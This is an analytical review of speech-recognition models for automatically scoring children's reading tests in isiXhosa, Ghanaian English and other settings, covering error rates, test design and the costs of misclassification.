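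The Whisper model was a compressed, English-only version, yet it did as well as a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on 53 languages. Language coverage therefore seems to matter less for scoring a small, fixed set of items than for transcription. With 600 examples of one item, a model can learn what a correct "hl" sounds like without knowing any other isiXhosa. But the three models also differ in size and design, so comparing English-only and multilingual versions of Whisper would give better evidence.

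Chevtchenko and colleagues also ran MMS, which supports isiXhosa, on the correct readings without fine-tuning it. They counted a transcript as right only if it matched the item exactly:

| Item | Correct readings | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| ewe | 689 | 40.9% |
| inja | 691 | 28.2% |
| molo | 709 | 25.0% |
| kude | 557 | 11.5% |
| hayi | 688 | 5.8% |
| d | 503 | 5.6% |
| n | 1,139 | 0.7% |
| v | 796 | 0.5% |
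| ng | 538 | 0.4% |
| hl | 423 | 0.2% |

The paper gives an overall figure of 6.9%, but the counts behind this table total 801 matches in 6,733 readings, or 11.9%. MMS matched 23% of the words but only 1% of the letters.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of a yes-or-no decision because the other models had trained on hundreds of examples of each item and MMS had trained on none. An exact match also fails if the child says "molo" twice or if MMS spells a letter sound in an unexpected way. Fine-tuning MMS on the same recordings would show how much of the gap comes from training rather than the type of decision.

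### Would the accuracy be as high in a school?

Accuracy would probably be lower in a school, which can't leave out the recordings on which people disagree. If a model marked 92.2% of the clear recordings correctly but only half of the disputed ones, and 15% of all recordings were disputed, its overall accuracy would be about 86%, below the 90% that EGRA requires of its assessors. Some disputed recordings may not have a right answer, but the program would still have to give the child a mark.

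The researchers divided the data at random and don't mention keeping each child's recordings together, so the same child could appear in both the training and test sets. This matters most for models trained on several items. A child who reads one word well probably reads others well too, so a model could use the child's voice to help predict the mark. Testing on children from new schools would remove this doubt.

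The researchers also used the test results to choose the best combinations of training examples. This makes the top scores too high, but probably only slightly, because each score is an average of 50 results.

The format of the test is a bigger obstacle. In the study, each item had its own recording, and at four seconds per recording a child would get through only 15 items a minute. In the standard test, a child who reads 60 letters in a minute spends one second on each. To score the standard test, a program would have to find where each answer starts and ends, and keep its place if the child skips a letter. The study didn't test whether a program could do this.

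Each item also needs its own labelled examples. At 600 examples per item, a list of 50 made-up words would need 30,000 recordings and, with three markers, 90,000 marks. Test developers replace made-up words so that children can't memorise them. For Zambia, USAID describes three versions of the list, two with 25 new words each and one with 50. For the letter test, it only changed the order of the letters. This kind of scoring therefore suits letters much better than made-up words.

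### How many marks would be wrong?

Chevtchenko and colleagues report a false positive rate of 3.6% and a false negative rate of 4.4% for the best Whisper model. By their definitions, 3.6% would be the share of incorrect readings that the model accepted, and 4.4% the share of correct readings that it rejected. In a test with equal numbers of each, the accuracy would then be

$$100 - \frac{3.6 + 4.4}{2} = 96\%$$

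The printed error rates of 3.6% and 4.4% look like shares of all the recordings, because together with the paper's accuracy of 92.2% they add up to about 100%. The same is true of the other models, to within half a point. Half of the recordings were correct readings and half were incorrect, so the error rates within each group would be about twice as high.

With the doubled rates, a child who reads 60 of 100 items correctly would get these average results:

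| Model and training examples per item | Incorrect readings accepted | Correct readings rejected | Child's score | Items marked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, 300 correct and 300 incorrect | 7.2% | 8.7% | 58 | 8 |
| Whisper, 200 correct and 300 incorrect | 6.1% | 13.0% | 55 | 10 |
| Whisper, 300 correct and 100 incorrect | 16.5% | 5.4% | 63 | 10 |
| wav2vec 2.0, 300 correct and 200 incorrect | 10.1% | 6.9% | 60 | 8 |
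| mHuBERT-147, 200 correct and 300 incorrect | 18.6% | 8.0% | 63 | 12 |

In the first row, Whisper rejects about five of the 60 correct readings and accepts about three of the 40 incorrect ones, so the score is 60 − 5 + 3 = 58. The wav2vec 2.0 model marks eight items wrongly but still gives the right score because the two kinds of error cancel out, so a correct total is weak evidence that the individual marks are correct.

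The errors cancel out only for children near the middle of the scale. With the best Whisper model, a child who can't read any items would score about 7 out of 100, and a child who reads them all would score about 91. A class that improved by ten items would seem to improve by only 8.4.

If the error rates are known, researchers can correct a group's average:

$$\text{True score} = \frac{\text{machine score} - 100a}{1 - a - r}$$

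Here a is the share of incorrect readings that the model accepts and r is the share of correct readings that it rejects. For the child in the table, (57.6 − 7.2) / 0.841 gives 60. But the correction works only if the rates stay the same. If a noisier room raised r from 9% to 15%, the child's machine score would fall by almost four points even if the child read just as well. In an evaluation that tests children before and after a programme, this could look like a decline in reading. Having people mark a sample of the recordings each time would reveal the change in r.

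Individual marks can't be corrected in this way. Errors also won't be spread evenly. Common letters appear several times in the EGRA grid, so a model that can't recognise a particular child's "n" may reject every "n" on the page.

### Which kind of error costs more?

Accepting a mistake can mean that a child who needs help doesn't get it. Rejecting a correct reading can discourage the child and waste the teacher's time. If a model estimates the probability p that a reading is correct, the average cost is lowest when it accepts the reading only if

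$$p > \frac{C_{accept}}{C_{accept} + C_{reject}}$$

where C_accept is the cost of accepting a mistake and C_reject the cost of rejecting a correct reading. If missing a mistake is three times as costly, the program should accept a reading only when it is at least 75% sure.

A screening test for struggling readers would normally use a high cut-off, because a teacher can check the children it picks out. A practice app might use a lower one, so that it doesn't keep telling children they are wrong when they are right. The table shows that changing the mix of training examples has a similar effect to moving the cut-off. When trained on fewer incorrect examples, Whisper rejected fewer correct readings but accepted more than twice as many mistakes.

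A rejection is also more likely to be wrong when most children can read the item. Chevtchenko and colleagues' test had equal numbers of correct and incorrect readings, but most children read "n" correctly. If 90 out of 100 pupils did so, the best Whisper model would reject about eight of the 90 correct readings and nine of the ten incorrect ones. Nearly half of the 17 rejected readings would be correct.

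### Reading speed in Ghana

Scoring a passage is easier than scoring single letters, partly because the score depends heavily on speed. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Literacy Assessment in West Africa*, tested passage scoring on pupils reading English aloud in Ghanaian classrooms. Most of the pupils spoke English as a second or third language. The researchers ran Whisper's large-v2 model without fine-tuning, compared its transcript with the passage and calculated words read correctly per minute.

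Whisper had a WER of 13.5% (a later version of the study gives 10.3%). Its scores averaged 110 words per minute, compared with 113 from human raters. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.96 and differed by five words per minute for the average pupil. On 45 recordings of American children, Whisper's WER was 10.2%, so accents and classroom noise seem to have added only a few points.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use the length of the same recording. Suppose two pupils each misread five words of a 100-word passage, and one takes 40 seconds while the other takes 80. Their true scores are 142.5 and 71.3 correct words per minute. A program that missed every mistake would give them 150 and 75, close to the true scores and in the right order. The study therefore shows that a program can measure reading speed, but it is much weaker evidence that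 a program can find mistakes.

Whisper seems to have missed some reading mistakes, since its transcripts left out some repetitions and errors that wav2vec 2.0 kept, as in "he locked he looked". But wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 25.2% and sometimes wrote Ghanaian pronunciations as other words, such as "russian" for "rushing". Whisper had the lower WER but was therefore not clearly better at finding mistakes.

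The results may not apply to beginners either. The pupils in the collection were aged 13 to 18, and their passages came from a test for fourth-graders. The researchers also picked 60 recordings partly because the audio was good and the pupil had finished the passage. A seven-year-old who stops after a few words would be much harder to score.

### Scoring stories instead of words

A program that scores a child's own story can tolerate more transcription errors, because the score depends on whether the child conveys the events and the characters' goals. The system that Louw and colleagues built for Afrikaans and isiXhosa preschoolers gave storytelling marks that were off by less than one point out of 16 on average, even though about three in ten characters in its transcripts were wrong.

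The system was much worse at marking answers to questions about the story. Its scores explained 20% of the variation in the experts' marks for Afrikaans and 8% for isiXhosa. With perfect transcripts, the figures were still only 29% and 6%, so transcription errors don't explain most of the problem. The language model that did the scoring was given about 200 examples but may not have learned what makes an answer acceptable, or the experts' marks may be inconsistent.

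The system also classified children by whether they needed help. For Afrikaans, it was right for 89% of the children, compared with 80% for the speech therapist. But as with the isiXhosa results, the reported scores imply that most children belonged to one group, and that putting every child in that group would have been right 82% to 93% of the time.

The researchers had also removed the assessor's voice by hand before transcribing the recordings. A school would need software to do this.

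### What schools can use in 2026

Henkel and colleagues, writing in August 2026, divide reading tasks by how much context they give a recogniser:

| Task | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Retelling a story or explaining an idea | Current recognisers are good enough |
| Reading a passage aloud, in a low-stakes test | Fine-tuning on 50 to 100 hours of child speech gets most of the way |
| Reading single words, letters or sounds | Needs models and data made for the task |

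This is expert opinion, and the article gives no error rates to support it. The first row is too optimistic for preschoolers and for many languages. Even after training on all the available child speech, Whisper got about half of the words wrong in isiXhosa preschoolers' stories. The system for scoring those stories also shows that errors can come from sources other than the transcript.

The last row fits the isiXhosa results better. Henkel and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a general model on a few hundred clips won't teach it to recognise speech sounds in general. Chevtchenko and colleagues used only a few hundred clips per item, but their models had to learn just ten items. The two positions are compatible if a school keeps the same items from one test to the next.

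KIRA, the English reading screener built by Dong and colleagues, tries to avoid collecting examples of every item. It marks single words as follows:

1. A speech detector cuts the recording into stretches that contain a voice.
2. A phoneme recogniser transcribes the sounds in each stretch.
3. The program compares these sounds with one or two accepted pronunciations of the word. Confusing similar sounds costs less, so "p" for "b" counts as a smaller error than "k" for "b".
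4. It also looks for the part of the stretch that fits the word best, so that a child who says "buh-buh-bear" can still get credit for "bear".

Adding a word to KIRA requires only its pronunciation, which is a great advantage over the isiXhosa method. But KIRA's recogniser still gets 23% of speech sounds wrong after fine-tuning. If those errors fell at random, it would transcribe a correctly read word of three sounds perfectly only 46% of the time (0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77), so KIRA can't require a perfect match. Treating confusions between similar sounds as smaller errors reduces the penalty for the recogniser's mistakes, but also for a child who reads "big" as "pig".

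Accents could also cause errors, because KIRA accepts only one pronunciation for 165 of the 170 words in its list, whereas EGRA assessors accept regional pronunciations. KIRA might also miss children who whisper, because its speech detector, Silero, discarded most of the whispering in tests of dictation software.

For passages, KIRA uses a word recogniser to count the words read correctly and its phoneme recogniser to show how a child misread a word. If the phoneme recogniser detects less than 60% of a word's expected sounds, the program leaves that word out of the detailed analysis instead of counting the missing sounds as the child's mistakes. If it detects none, the program treats the word as skipped, which could be unfair if noise drowned out the child's voice.

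Dong and colleagues have tested the two recognisers but not the marks. They plan to compare the phoneme results with experts' labels and to try KIRA in classrooms, but have not yet done so, so it is not yet known how useful KIRA is for finding struggling readers.

Work on African languages has reached school trials. *Digitization of early grade reading assessments in Tanzania using voice AI*, a conference talk from March 2026, describes models fine-tuned on the speech of Swahili-speaking children to recognise letter sounds, syllables and made-up words. *Findings from developing an AI-supported early literacy assessment for student self-assessment*, a talk at the same conference, describes a system that works offline and was trained on recordings of over 500 Tanzanian pupils. Its developers compared it with a traditional early grade reading assessment (EGRA), which is the right test, but the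 talk's summary doesn't report how often the program and the assessors gave the same mark. It describes the character and word error rates as satisfactory without giving them.
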